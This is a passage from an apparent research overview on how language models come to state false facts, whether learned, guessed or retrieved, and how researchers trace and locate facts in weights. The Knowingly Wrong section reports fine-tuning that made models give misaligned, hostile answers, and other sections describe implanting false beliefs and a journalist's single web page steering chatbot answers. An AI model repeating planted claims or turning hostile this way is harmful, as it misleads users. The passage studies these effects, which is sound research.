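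The models' answers often changed suddenly after long periods of little change. Some of this suddenness comes from the measurement, because the more likely answer to a question switches when its lead crosses zero, even if the lead has been falling steadily. But the researchers counted wrong answers across all the questions, so a sudden rise means that many answers switched at about the same time.

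To see where in the network the change occurs, the researchers converted the hidden states at each layer into word scores and calculated the true answer's lead over the false one. In a model with 36 layers, the false answers overtook the true ones mainly from layer 25 onwards. At the last layer, the true answer trailed by an average of about 7.3 nats when all the text was false and 1.5 when half was. When a tenth was false, the true answer still led by an average of 3 to 4 nats in the late layers, although the false answer was already ahead on some questions.

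In another test, Churina and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from the model before false training. This restored the true answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases and worked best in the late layers. That doesn't show that the late layers store the false fact, because in Geva and colleagues' account of recall, attention brings the answer to that position only in the upper layers. Replacing the state there in earlier layers would therefore do little, wherever the fact is stored. The training also damaged the models more generally. When asked to justify a false answer, they gave coherent explanations at first, but after about 1,000 training steps they produced loops and fragments.

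A model's hidden states could also show that it has learned a statement without treating it as true. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. In a harder test, the researchers taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true facts and trained new probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed all of the invented events from after the model's original training and three of the five plausible ones from before it.

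*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* finds a similar loss of the signal for falsehood, but only for the false fact a model has learned. On its measure of how strongly a model's hidden states mark a statement as false, models scored 0.006 for the false fact they had learned and 0.324 for false facts taught to other models. If these results extend to obscure facts, a developer could not expect a model's hidden states to mark the attribution to Moss as doubtful once the model has thoroughly learned it.

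### Effects on unrelated answers

Training on false answers can change how a model behaves in general, in addition to priming it to use particular words. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with five versions of each set ranging from slightly wrong to absurd. One mild trivia answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while the most extreme version had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, those that showed harmful or hostile tendencies. After training on the mathematics sets, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent with the mildest errors to over 60 percent with the most extreme.

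The models gave wrong answers in their own words but still gave the correct option a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict causes the misalignment. They tested this one event at a time, on 12 recent events for which the model strongly favoured the truth. For each event, they made one set of answers that simply asserted a false outcome and another that presented it as part of a coherent story.

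Models trained on the plain assertions gave more misaligned answers when their hidden states still favoured the truth. The correlation was 0.96 when the researchers left out one exception, a fact about Pluto. The story version caused less misalignment than the plain assertions for 11 of the 12 facts. Two filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2 percent of either set, so ordinary screening would not have stopped either one.

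The strong correlation does not establish the cause. The wording of the two sets also differed enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart, and a model trained on absurd answers may be learning to answer in bad faith. The researchers trained models only on questions and answers, not on documents like those in web data.

They also chose facts that the model already knew well. If their explanation is right, the damage depends on how strongly the model still favours the truth. A false name for the designer of an obscure lighthouse should do little harm of this kind, because the model knows almost nothing that the name could contradict.

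## Was a wrong answer learned, guessed or retrieved?

A chatbot that names Moss as the designer of the Skerrin lighthouse may have learned the name from a false page in its training data. It may have learned nothing about the designer and guessed. Or the product may have searched the web, found the false page and given its text to the model with the question. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The user sees the same confident answer in all three cases.

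Each kind of error needs a different fix. If the website's owner corrects the page, a retrieval error should stop once the search engine has updated its copy, but a name the model has already learned will stay in its weights. To fix a learned error, the developer has to change the weights or train again on cleaner data. A guess has no false page behind it to remove, so the developer has to give the model the missing fact or train it to decline the question.

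A single answer can also mix sources. Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that Microsoft's Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but still described him as the current pope. The date most likely came from a recent web page, and the description from older training text that was true when written.

Some wrong answers are not learned, guessed or retrieved. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a benchmark in which the British fact-checking charity asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, Google's Gemini once answered 12,210. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to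 1 August, 14,526, so its answer still included the arrivals on 1 August. The subtraction was correct and both numbers apparently were too, so correcting a web page or the training data would not have prevented the mistake.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds technical but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. During digitisation, "vegetative" from one column of text ended up next to "electron" from another.

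Decades later the phrase appeared again in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. The cause was apparently unrelated, a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. One was the subject of a contested retraction from a Springer Nature journal, and Elsevier tried to justify the term in another before issuing a correction.

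Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl, the public web archive, was the most likely source.

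GPT-3 is very unlikely to have guessed such an odd phrase repeatedly, so the tests are good evidence that it learned the phrase from text. They are weaker evidence that the text came from Common Crawl, because GPT-3 not only had different training data from GPT-2 but also had more than a hundred times as many weights, and larger models retain more rare items. OpenAI has not published the exact contents of GPT-3's training data, so the link remains an inference.

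The case also doesn't show that one false page is enough. The phrase had at least four sources by 2019 (two scans and two Iranian papers), and nobody knows how many copies of each the training data contained. The prompts also came from the original papers, so a model that had memorised the scanned text could complete them even if it would never recommend the technique to a user who asked how to photograph a cell. The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s, which suggests that AI tools were writing it into new text, but authors could also have copied it from each other.

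Claude 3.5 comes from a different company than GPT-3, so it must have learned the phrase separately, from its own training data. The error can persist from model to model as long as the faulty pages stay online and developers keep collecting them. This is a simpler explanation than Snoswell and colleagues' suggestion that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems. A keyword filter would exclude the faulty pages but, as the researchers point out, it would also exclude articles that explain the error. Those articles complicate tests of newer models, because a model that completes the phrase today might have learned it from the news coverage.

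### When one web page is enough

A retrieved error needs much less support. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. In the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. No developer could collect the page, train a model on it and release that model in a day, so the systems must have retrieved the page when someone asked.

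Germain also published a page about made-up traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When the host searched for the topic during the interview, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, described two of the officers as real people.

Both subjects were easy targets because almost nobody else had written about them. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search-trend data for the hot-dog topic was a flat line. Similarly, no other page contradicts the one naming Rudd as the keeper of the Skerrin lighthouse. But a model would probably not retain the claim about Rudd after one exposure in pretraining, whereas a search engine can find the page every time someone asks.

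Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own page naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but when someone asked a chatbot, it still named Germain. He thinks this happened because several other pages now mentioned his title, including his own article for the BBC. That article said the title was false, but it may still have helped the search system connect his name with the subject. This is his guess, and an informal contest between two reporters can't confirm it.

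Chatbots with web access do considerably better on subjects that many outlets cover. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. The chatbots were also more likely than ordinary search engines to challenge a false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, though they still challenged the stories in most cases.

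Publishing a correction does not always stop models from repeating a false claim. In a separate trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, and multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the material. Some of the questions concerned AI-generated images, though, and a model can get those wrong by misinterpreting the image rather than by repeating a false claim from a web page.

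A link under an answer doesn't prove that the answer was retrieved, either. Germain says that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information, and Sims reports that chatbots often gave links that didn't match the sources they cited. A reader who opens the link and doesn't find Moss there learns little about where the name came from.

### Influence functions

If an answer comes from the weights, researchers can look for the training texts behind it. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one more document joined the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. For a page z and an answer a, the formula is

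influence = −∇log P(a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z)

The symbol ∇ is a list of slopes, one for each weight. The first list gives the direction of weight changes that would make the answer more likely. The last, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the page would move the weights. If the two directions agree, the influence is positive. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights move. Its inverse reduces the contribution of weights that can't move much without raising the loss on the other training texts.

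In an invented model with only two weights, suppose that raising either weight by 1 would raise log P(Moss) by 1, and that the page pushes both upwards with a strength of 2. The first weight matters to a lot of other text and has a curvature of 10. The second has a curvature of 0.5. Ignoring any interaction between the weights, the influence is

1 × 2/10 + 1 × 2/0.5 = 4.2

Almost all of it comes from the second weight. Researchers divide by the number of training documents to get the predicted change in log probability. With 1,000 documents, adding the page would raise log P(Moss) by 0.0042.

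For a real model, H is enormous because it has a row and a column for every weight, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it and included only the weights in the feed-forward layers. Computing the slopes for every training document would cost as much as pretraining, which they put at millions of dollars, and a researcher would have to repeat it for each question. They tried two shortcuts. The first kept only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the question, which misses influential texts that use other words. The second compressed the slopes for the questions so that hundreds of questions could share one pass through the documents. Even then, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

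"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that the influence on a model's output was usually spread over many training documents rather than concentrated in a handful. A training text had a significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. If that holds for obscure facts, a page saying "The Skerrin lighthouse was the work of Moss" could strongly affect the answer to "Who designed the Skerrin lighthouse?", while "Moss designed the Skerrin lighthouse" would hardly affect it.

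Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match the results of real retraining poorly. The functions come closer to approximating a small adjustment of the finished model that adds the page while keeping the weights and outputs near their current values. They can therefore miss a page that mattered early in training, when it could affect how the model came to represent lighthouses in general. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. Their most basic objection is that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in the model's behaviour.

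### Texts that state a fact and texts that influence it

TrackStar, a related method from Google DeepMind, makes each search faster by doing most of the computation once, in advance. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a set of 365 million web passages containing 160 billion tokens. For each passage they computed the slopes, applied a correction similar to the Hessian, and compressed the result to a list of about 65,000 numbers. The index takes up 87 terabytes. To trace an answer, TrackStar computes the same kind of list for the question and answer, then ranks all the passages by cosine similarity. This prevents long passages from ranking highly just because their slopes are large.

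The researchers compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods on 5,415 facts. For each fact, they checked whether each method's top ten passages included one that supported it. They also trained the finished model for one step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
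|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had two to four times the effect on the model. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar selected.

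Many of the influential passages only made the answer easier to guess. The model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" when completing a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. In another case, the model had to name a man's native language, and the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

The comparison doesn't prove that passages stating a fact are unimportant for learning it, because the one-step test measures only what a passage can still teach the finished model. If a page taught the model about Moss earlier in training, the model may already predict that page well, so further training on it would change little. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with very common facts. TrackStar also has an advantage in the one-step test because it ranks passages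 by slopes from the same finished model. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and after longer training.

The researchers also used TrackStar to search for the passages behind 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 percent of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the passages matched the question or answer only in part, for example by sharing a name, and the researchers conclude that the model was often guessing from partial information.

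This is the most direct evidence that guesses outnumber learned falsehoods, and it comes from real training data rather than a theorem such as the singleton bound. But it can't rule out that any particular wrong answer came from a false page. For correct facts, TrackStar found a supporting passage only about half the time, and it could just as easily miss a page that names Moss. The model also got only 32.4 percent of facts right on the full set of questions, which is weak by current standards, so it was likely to guess more often than a better model would.

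### Word-for-word matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. The tool does not estimate how much the training data influenced the answer. For the largest OLMo model it supports, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of 450 tokens.

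The program is fast because it searches a sorted list of the texts that start at every position in the training data, ordered like the entries in a dictionary. To find the longest match for a phrase, it looks up where the phrase would belong and checks the entries on either side. It then keeps the matches made up of the longest and rarest words, shows up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

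Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer, or as evidence for it. If OLMo writes a common sentence about the Space Needle and the tool shows ten pages containing the same words, the model might have learned the fact from any of them or from a page that phrases it differently. For a one-word answer such as "Moss", a match is almost no help in identifying the source, because the name appears on many pages about other people.

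Small changes in wording can also defeat the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions the researchers had renamed. It did better than a rival method on 7-token extracts, since few of them contained a renamed item. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points lower than the rival's. A chatbot's retelling of the Moss story in its own words would be hard to trace for the same reason.

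### Checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive

The first check is to ask again in a new conversation with web search switched off. If the model now declines or gives various other names, the first answer probably came from a web page. If it still names Moss, the model can produce the name without searching, though the original answer may still have relied on a web page. A model also can't have learned a claim that first appeared after its developer finished collecting training data.

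The next step is to reword the question and repeat each version many times. If a model gives Moss 5 percent of the time, the name has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 answers, but less than a 1 percent chance of not appearing in 100. Widely varying names suggest guessing, and the comparison with other obscure lighthouses shows whether a recurring name is specific to Skerrin. If search can't be switched off, the repetitions should cover several days, because search results change. When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years, so the wrong answer was outdated rather than a random guess.

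If the training data is open, anyone with enough computing power can search it for documents that mention both Skerrin and Moss. The TrackStar results suggest that ordinary word search is the best tool for this, but someone then has to read the documents to see what they claim. If no document mentions both, even under other spellings, the model probably guessed or confused two subjects. If some do, the model could have learned the name from them, but it might have guessed anyway. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is searching Common Crawl. A page found there was available to the developer, but filters may have removed it, as Graf and colleagues found they did with most web comments.

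The only direct test of whether the suspect documents caused the error is to retrain the model without them. Researchers have to remove every retelling of the claim, not just the page they first noticed, and repeat the runs, because chance differences between runs can be large. Training the finished model for one more step on the false page takes much less compute, but it tests whether the page could teach the model to answer "Moss" now, not whether it did so during the original training.

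## Can one fact be located in the weights?

Finding the training page that led a model to name Moss doesn't show where the model stores the link between Moss and the Skerrin lighthouse. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks disagree about whether a fact like this is stored in any particular place. Some think it has a small place of its own, perhaps a few units in one layer, which researchers could find and examine. Others think it is spread across many parts of the network that also help store other facts. The key-value picture of feed-forward layers fits both positions, because a fact could have its own key or draw on hundreds of shared ones.

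### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known evidence that a fact can be located in a small part of a model's weights. Its method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about a fact's subject and then tests which single repair restores the answer.

It uses three kinds of run on the same sentence, such as "The Skerrin lighthouse was the work of". In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the program saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which lighthouse the sentence is about. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program resets one hidden state, at one position and one layer, to its clean value. The rest of the computation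 then continues as usual. The researchers repeat this for every position and layer, and calculate

total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(answer, one state restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

The table shows invented results for a 48-layer model that has learned the false answer, Moss. The clean probability is 0.60 and the corrupted probability is 0.02, so the total effect is 0.58.

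| Restored state | Probability of Moss | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| First token of "Skerrin lighthouse", layer 15 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Last token of "Skerrin lighthouse", layer 15 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Last token of "Skerrin lighthouse", layer 40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Final position in the sentence, layer 40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The indirect effects add up to more than the total effect because some of these states lie on the same route, and restoring one also repairs those that depend on it. The large effect in the last row is unsurprising, since by layer 40 the answer has reached the position where the model makes its prediction. The effect at the end of the subject's name in layer 15 is more informative because it occurs long before the model has to name a designer.

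Meng and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 XL when they averaged over 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that position recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

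Meng and colleagues also restored an early state at the subject's last token while holding the later feed-forward layers there to their corrupted outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so these states must work through the feed-forward layers above them. They therefore proposed that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts at the subject's last token, and conjectured that any of those layers could store any fact.

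Even if this is right, it narrows the search less than it seems to. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 XL has around 20 million weights, and researchers often have to restore several neighbouring layers at once to see a clear effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used groups of five by default. Tracing is also bound to point to the subject's tokens, because they are the only ones it corrupts.

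The location can also change with the wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used three differently worded sentences to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL. The strongest layer was 16 for one sentence, 12 for another and 20 for the third. These examples come from a demonstration of a software tool, not a systematic test, but the strongest layer should not vary by eight layers if the fact has one fixed location.

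### Knowledge neurons

A year before causal tracing, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to locate facts in individual neurons, which are much smaller than layers. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer, consisting of a key and its value, and its activation is how strongly the key matches the input. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each.

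For a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up its contributions to the probability of "Dublin". With everything else fixed, the sum is approximately

score = P(Dublin, neuron at normal activation) − P(Dublin, neuron at zero)

If the probability is 0.50 normally and 0.38 with the neuron set to zero, the neuron scores 0.12. The researchers kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as much as the best one. They then compared several wordings of the same fact and discarded neurons that did not appear in most of them, since those probably responded to the wording.

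This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. For comparison, the researchers chose similar numbers of neurons simply for being highly active. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent.

The number of neurons is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average was between two and five. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, also shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore represent the relation "capital of" rather than Ireland or Dublin.

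If these are relative changes, as they appear to be, a 29 percent reduction would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and that answer could easily remain the most likely one. Its remaining support would come from outside the four neurons.

Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in the top layers, while Meng and colleagues pointed to the middle layers. The two teams used different kinds of model and examined different positions in the input. Dai and colleagues examined the blank, where the model predicts the answer, so their neurons may help produce "Dublin" after an earlier part of the network has retrieved it.

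### What knowledge neurons encode

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They looked for neurons that make BERT put "these" or "those" before a plural noun and "this" or "that" before a singular one. The search found one neuron for plural and another for singular, as readily as it had found neurons for capitals. It found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun that they tried.

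Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to come before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons changed which form the model preferred in at most 5.2 percent of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

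Whether such a pattern counts as knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined. Users will still see the false name even if a reliable tendency to produce "Moss" after "the Skerrin lighthouse was the work of" is only a pattern. The more important finding for locating a fact is that switching off the neurons rarely changed the model's answer. The neurons contribute to the answer, but the rest of the network can usually produce it without them.

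In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) find that models recall a fact through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favor the correct answer. In an invented example, three mechanisms each give the answer Moss a lead of 1 nat over Airey. Together they give the model a 95 percent probability of choosing Moss over Airey. Removing any one of them reduces the lead to 2 nats and the probability to 88 percent. A researcher who tested the mechanisms one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered much, although together they determine the answer.

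The early layers are especially hard to analyze. Interpretability researchers spent months studying how Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, looks up which of three sports an athlete plays. After the first few layers, a simple classifier could identify the sport from the hidden state at the end of the athlete's name. But the classifier's accuracy rose gradually across layers, and the researchers could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer.

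Researchers may find little readable structure behind a single fact. Knowing that Michael Jordan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out what George Brett played, so a network can't use a general rule with intermediate steps that a researcher could recognise. It has to memorise each athlete's sport separately, and nothing in training favours storing these facts in a form people can read.

### Where information passes and where an edit works

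If a fact is stored in one place in the weights, editing the weights there should be the best way to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact to locate it in the model, then tried to replace it with a false one by editing a single feed-forward layer, and repeated the attempt at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the maximum possible increase in the false answer's probability.

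The strength of the trace at a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would work. In most layers the correlation was near zero, and in layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, it was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent. Editing layer 6 worked well even for facts whose traces were strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

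These figures could be low because the edits left very little variation for tracing to explain, with average scores above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues also tried methods whose success varied more, and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. For a developer who wants to remove a false fact, the erasure result matters most, because knowing a fact's location should help most with erasing it.

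Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes while the model processes a sentence, which may not be where a change to the weights would alter the answer. They do not conclude that the method is wrong. Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose layer 8 adds 3 to the score for Moss. If a developer changes layer 15 so that it adds 5 to the score for Airey, the model will answer Airey, even though layer 8 still adds 3 to the score for Moss.

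This reply allows causal tracing to still describe recall, but it weakens a common argument for localisation. Researchers often argue that a fact is stored in a particular part of the network by changing that part and showing that the answer changes. If changing many other layers has the same effect, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

### Neurons for whole subjects

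Recent work has found clearer signs of a small place, but for subjects rather than single facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to one person or place whatever the sentence says about it. They gave models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron by

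stability = (average activation)² / standard deviation

with activations measured relative to the neuron's usual level. A neuron that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 10 scores only 10.

The researchers tested 200 well-known names in Qwen2.5-7B. For 99 percent of them, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris responded to the city's name in other languages. When the researchers multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had a similarly specific effect.

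They also replaced the name in a question with an X, gave the X an average hidden state for known names, and activated the neuron for one person or place at that position. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely first tokens for 63 percent of the questions, compared with 2 percent when they activated the wrong neuron. The 63 percent is probably somewhat too high, because they tested only questions for which the right answer was already in the top five with the real name in place, and they chose the best activation strength for each name.

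This is much stronger evidence for a specific location than a four-neuron set that lowers a probability by 29 percent. But the neuron gives access to everything the model has learned about Obama, and the facts appear to be stored in later parts of the network. Disabling an equivalent neuron for the Skerrin lighthouse would block access to Airey and Pell as well as Moss. Such a neuron might also serve more than one subject, since one neuron on the list ranked first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

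A model may not have such a neuron for an obscure lighthouse. Yona and colleagues chose popular names, and found weaker and less consistent effects in the Llama, Mistral and OLMo models they tested.

Individual neurons may be more useful than many researchers had assumed. Because of superposition, researchers have often studied features found by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons give an equally sparse description, and use them to trace the steps of a computation. In a sparse description, only a few units matter for any one answer, but those units may also matter for other answers.

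A link could also be compact between features while many neurons share it. Beckmann suggests measuring how far a model's output feature, such as "plays basketball", depends on a single input feature:

concentration = largest weight / sum of all weights (ignoring signs)

Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a result of 0.9, which would suggest a stored link from one feature to another. Four equal weights give 0.25, which would suggest that the network combines several clues. Beckmann proposes this as a hypothesis to test, and researchers would first have to identify the features correctly.

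### Differences between model families

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-style models, and other models may recall facts using different components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (September 2025) repeats causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 correctly completed facts for each. Restoring early feed-forward layers generally had the largest effect in the GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

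The DeepSeek models in the comparison are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on text from its own R1 model, so they are not an independent family. Each mostly behaved like the model it was based on. This suggests that the difference arises before or during the original pretraining, and that further training does little to change it.

A second test gave a different result. The researchers restored the subject's hidden state but kept the most important layers of one type at their corrupted outputs, then measured how much this reduced the effect of restoring the state.

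| Model | Attention kept corrupted | Feed-forward kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

From this table alone, feed-forward layers appear decisive in all four models, and attention seems to matter least in the two based on Qwen. The researchers argue that the test underestimates attention because information can get around a blocked attention layer by other routes. They also switched off five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the top words at the end of the subject's name were related to the subject. Switching off early attention layers substantially lowered this count in the Qwen models. The count measures information about the subject in general rather than the recall of one fact.

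There were exceptions within families too. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in this last test, unlike the larger Llama-3.1-8B, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The safest reading is that feed-forward layers matter in every family, and that early attention also matters in most Qwen models and some others. Yona and colleagues also found their clearest single-neuron effects in a Qwen model. The two findings are compatible if early attention gathers the parts of a name and a feed-forward neuron then responds to the whole name.

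All 17 models are dense, so every token passes through all the weights in each layer. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each block has many alternative feed-forward layers and sends each token through only a few. In those models, a fact could depend on which of these layers the subject's tokens reach, so results from dense models may not carry over.

### Finding a false fact that nobody has noticed

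These methods require the researcher to specify what to look for. Causal tracing requires a sentence and the answer whose probability will be tracked. The search for knowledge neurons also requires the answer, and the search for a subject's neuron requires the subject's name. Someone who already suspects that a model links Moss to Skerrin can use these methods to examine the link, but the methods don't produce a list of the model's errors.

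The tool from Benz and colleagues comes closer to an open search. It converts the values in a model's feed-forward layers into ranked lists of words, which a user can search for a keyword. But the user has to think of the keyword, most values are hard to interpret this way, and many of the results for "moss" would presumably concern the plant.

A developer could instead work through a long list of facts. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact, so the 27,738 in their collection would take about four days on one processor, and far longer with a large model. The bigger problem is that this would identify a set of neurons for each fact without showing which facts are wrong. To find the errors, the developer would have to compare the model's answers with a reliable source. That comparison doesn't require looking at the weights, and there may be no reliable source for a fact such as who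 designed an obscure lighthouse.

Weak associations are even harder to locate. Hase and colleagues traced only facts that the model completed correctly, as did the comparison of model families. If a single page has raised the probability of Moss to 0.02, corrupting the subject can lower it by at most 0.02, and restoring one hidden state will usually recover only part of that. Such a small change could be hard to distinguish from the effects of the noise. The methods therefore work best on associations that are strong enough for users to have already noticed them.

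A false fact might be easier to find if it looked different from a true one. Benz and colleagues give an example in which they edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that it would give Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, a word associated with South Africa first appeared among the top ten candidates at layer 39. Afterwards, "Germany" was the top candidate as early as layer 24. This difference probably comes from the editing method rather than from the fact being false, and a true fact inserted in the same way might also appear early. A falsehood from a web page enters the weights through ordinary training, so there is no reason to expect it to leave this trace.

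Better tools also could not show whether an isolated claim is true. Training treats true and false statements alike, so even a perfect method that found a link between the Skerrin lighthouse and Rudd could not show whether he was its keeper in 1902. Only other information could help, such as a page stating that Rudd was born in 1899. If the model had learned that as well, the two claims would conflict, and a researcher could look for the conflict in the model's hidden states or ask it about Rudd's age.

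## Can one fact be corrected in the weights?

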